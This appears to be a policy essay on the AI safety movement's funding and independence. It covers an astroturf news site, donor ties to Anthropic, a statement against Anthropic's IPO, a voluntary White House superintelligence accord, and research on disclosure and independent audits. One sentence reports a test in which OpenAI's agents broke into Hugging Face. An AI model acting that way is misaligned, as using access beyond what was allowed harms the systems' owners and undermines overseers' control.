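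Only about 15% of Acutus's articles concerned AI. Others favoured drug companies, the cryptocurrency lobby and Republican candidates for the Senate, so a different client could have paid for the site, or Novus could have run it to impress all of them. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* sets out the same links and concedes that they are not conclusive proof. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and OpenAI have both distanced themselves from the site, which had almost no readers and stopped publishing once the story broke.

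Some critics of the industry went further than Johnston. The Tech Oversight Project stated as fact that Leading the Future was behind the site. PauseAI, which Acutus had attacked after the petrol bombing, wrote in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that the investigation pointed to OpenAI as the likely backer. People who ask the public to trust their judgement about extinction should be strict about evidence that suits them.

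Johnston (2026) had raised a similar suspicion in January in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, which pointed to oddly similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. Similar wording suggests coordination, but it doesn't show who, if anyone, paid for the posts. One reader of the Acutus investigation reasonably asked Johnston's own publication to say who funded it.

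### Safety donors and Anthropic

A few rich people have paid for much of the safety movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that two of the most influential, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the organisation that gives away Moskovitz's money, now called Coefficient Giving. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

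In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that SB 53, the California safety law his company had supported, spared businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, because a revenue threshold spares them most of the burden of a fixed cost.

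Anthropic's draft of a federal law is harder to defend. After it leaked, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than no law, given how many state rules it would override. Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei answered at length, listing decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that those costs were real, but they don't show whether this bill served the public.

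Whether the charge of favouring Anthropic holds therefore depends on what a campaign demands. A federal law that replaced stricter state rules might well suit the company. A ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute want, would stop Anthropic from building what its investors are paying for. The institute also doesn't depend on those investors, since its largest gift, cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network.

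Donors could still influence what campaigners leave out. Daniel Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates aren't raising the alarm to help AI companies, but that many risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. Coefficient Giving declined to comment to the newspaper, and Tallinn didn't reply. Anthropic has said that good governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself.

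The movement's money also goes to people with audiences. In September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a popular YouTube channel, said the safety side had offered her money. An offer isn't evidence of a secret deal, and ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, openly defends paying creators as a way to close a "massive awareness gap with the public". Hank Green took ControlAI's sponsorship and still said he doubted AI would kill everyone. But accounts like Hossenfelder's give viewers reason to wonder which other creators who worry about AI have a sponsor, and creators can answer that only by saying who pays them.

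### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They also objected that in February the company had dropped its promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards weren't good enough. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the center also alleges Anthropic tried to weaken safety bills in California and New York.

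Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company had answered similar criticism in September by citing its tests for dangerous abilities and "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

The statement makes it hard to argue that the movement simply does marketing for Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from Moskovitz's foundation, but it attacked a company he had invested in, on the day when doing so could cost the company the most. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute also signed the statement.

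The signatures are weaker evidence about the movement as a whole, because many of the signatories don't belong to it. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop faster. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI for a token salary. So some of the people behind a statement against one company's influence have ties to another company. These ties don't undermine Hendrycks's argument that a company can't convincingly call itself safe while weakening its promises.

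The Center for AI Safety's own newsletter describes a movement closer to Anthropic than the statement suggests. *AISN #86* complains that safety organisations have criticised Anthropic relatively little, for fear of losing money or jobs, and calls the company's leadership "roughly" the field's sole funder. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin have all given large sums, so this is an exaggeration unless the company's early investors count as leadership.

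Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so the pledge is worth about $12 billion for every 1% of Anthropic they own. By comparison, technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety over the previous decade. Even if most of the new money goes to other causes, Anthropic's founders could soon become by far the largest funders of the people who are supposed to criticise them.

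### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The voluntary standards that Trump and the industry signed on 29 September 2026 began with a conversation at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, where Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to the House Speaker, Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The company has backed super PACs that call safety campaigners "doomers".

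Under the one-page accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, and should prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should both check that the controls work. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. The heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting but didn't sign.

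None of this is legally binding. The accord sets no penalties or deadline and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-regulation". Zuckerberg told reporters it was a start, and the text states that turning the measures into law may make sense.

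Campaigners can claim some credit. Two weeks after calling the fear of AI a hoax, Trump was asking companies to let outsiders check whether their models were under control. The accord also covers training, so its terms would have applied to the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, while some of the bills in Congress might not have.

But the accord is a weak form of what campaigners wanted, and the companies wrote much of it. It doesn't include a slowdown, although the heads of two of the companies had asked for one that month. It also gave Trump an alternative he could favor over legislation. In effect, this co-opted the campaign, whatever Zuckerberg intended, though so far it hasn't reduced the campaign's support. Senator Mark Warner called Trump unserious about the risks, and Democrats in Congress kept asking for stronger protections. If Congress made the audits compulsory,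 the accord would look more like a first step.

Trump's order that government agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" may cause longer-lasting trouble. Campaigners had spent years teaching people that superintelligence is a future technology that governments should ban. Official documents now use almost the same word for a chatbot that helps with homework, so a voter who hears about a "ban on superintelligence" could reasonably think it would ban that chatbot.

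Five of the six companies behind the new accord, all except xAI, have made promises like these before. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to Joe Biden, and eight more followed in September, according to The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored these 15 companies, and Apple, which joined later, on what they had publicly shown they were doing. On average, the companies earned just over half of the available points, but only 17% for protecting their models from theft. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders had no way to know.

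### What protects a campaign

Disclosure of sponsorship helps if people notice it. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015) showed people political attack adverts and found that those from unknown groups worked better than those from candidates. Telling viewers about the group's donors removed the advantage. But a vague label achieves little. When Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans (2016) showed people a sponsored article laid out like news, fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. The word "ad" on a mother's Instagram video is also too vague, because it doesn't identify the advertiser as a political group. Safety groups could name themselves and their main donors in every video they pay for, even where no law requires it.

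Varied funding should make it easier to refuse a donor, though the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis (2019) argues that in the 1920s a sympathetic foundation, the Garland Fund, moved the civil rights organisation NAACP away from its campaign against lynching and towards lawsuits over education. The fund's leaders supported the cause and had no product to sell, but they still had considerable influence over the NAACP's priorities. They may have used it well, since the lawsuits eventually led to the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools. Organisations that depend on Anthropic's founders could be in the same position, however generous the founders are.

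When a demand is specific, people can tell whether a promise to meet it has been broken. Anthropic had written down when it would pause, so everyone could see that it had dropped that commitment. It would be much harder to tell whether anyone had abandoned the accord's vaguer "robust" controls. Still, clear wording didn't stop Anthropic from withdrawing its commitment, because nobody outside the company could enforce it.

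The best evidence concerns independent verification. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors they were required to hire to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For half of them, the state assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others re-check some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less.

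AI audits are harder because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. Outsiders can still find things a company would rather not emphasise. Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report, although it agreed that the risk was low. METR needed Anthropic's permission to get access.

The accord doesn't say who picks the auditors, and the Gujarat result suggests that this matters more than most of what it does settle. GAAIA, a bill in Congress, goes further. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, it would have a federal office license the auditors, require developers of the most advanced AI to hire one, and have the auditor judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate. Companies would apparently still choose from the licensed firms, so the problem seen in Gujarat would remain unless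 the office also assigned the auditors and controlled their pay.
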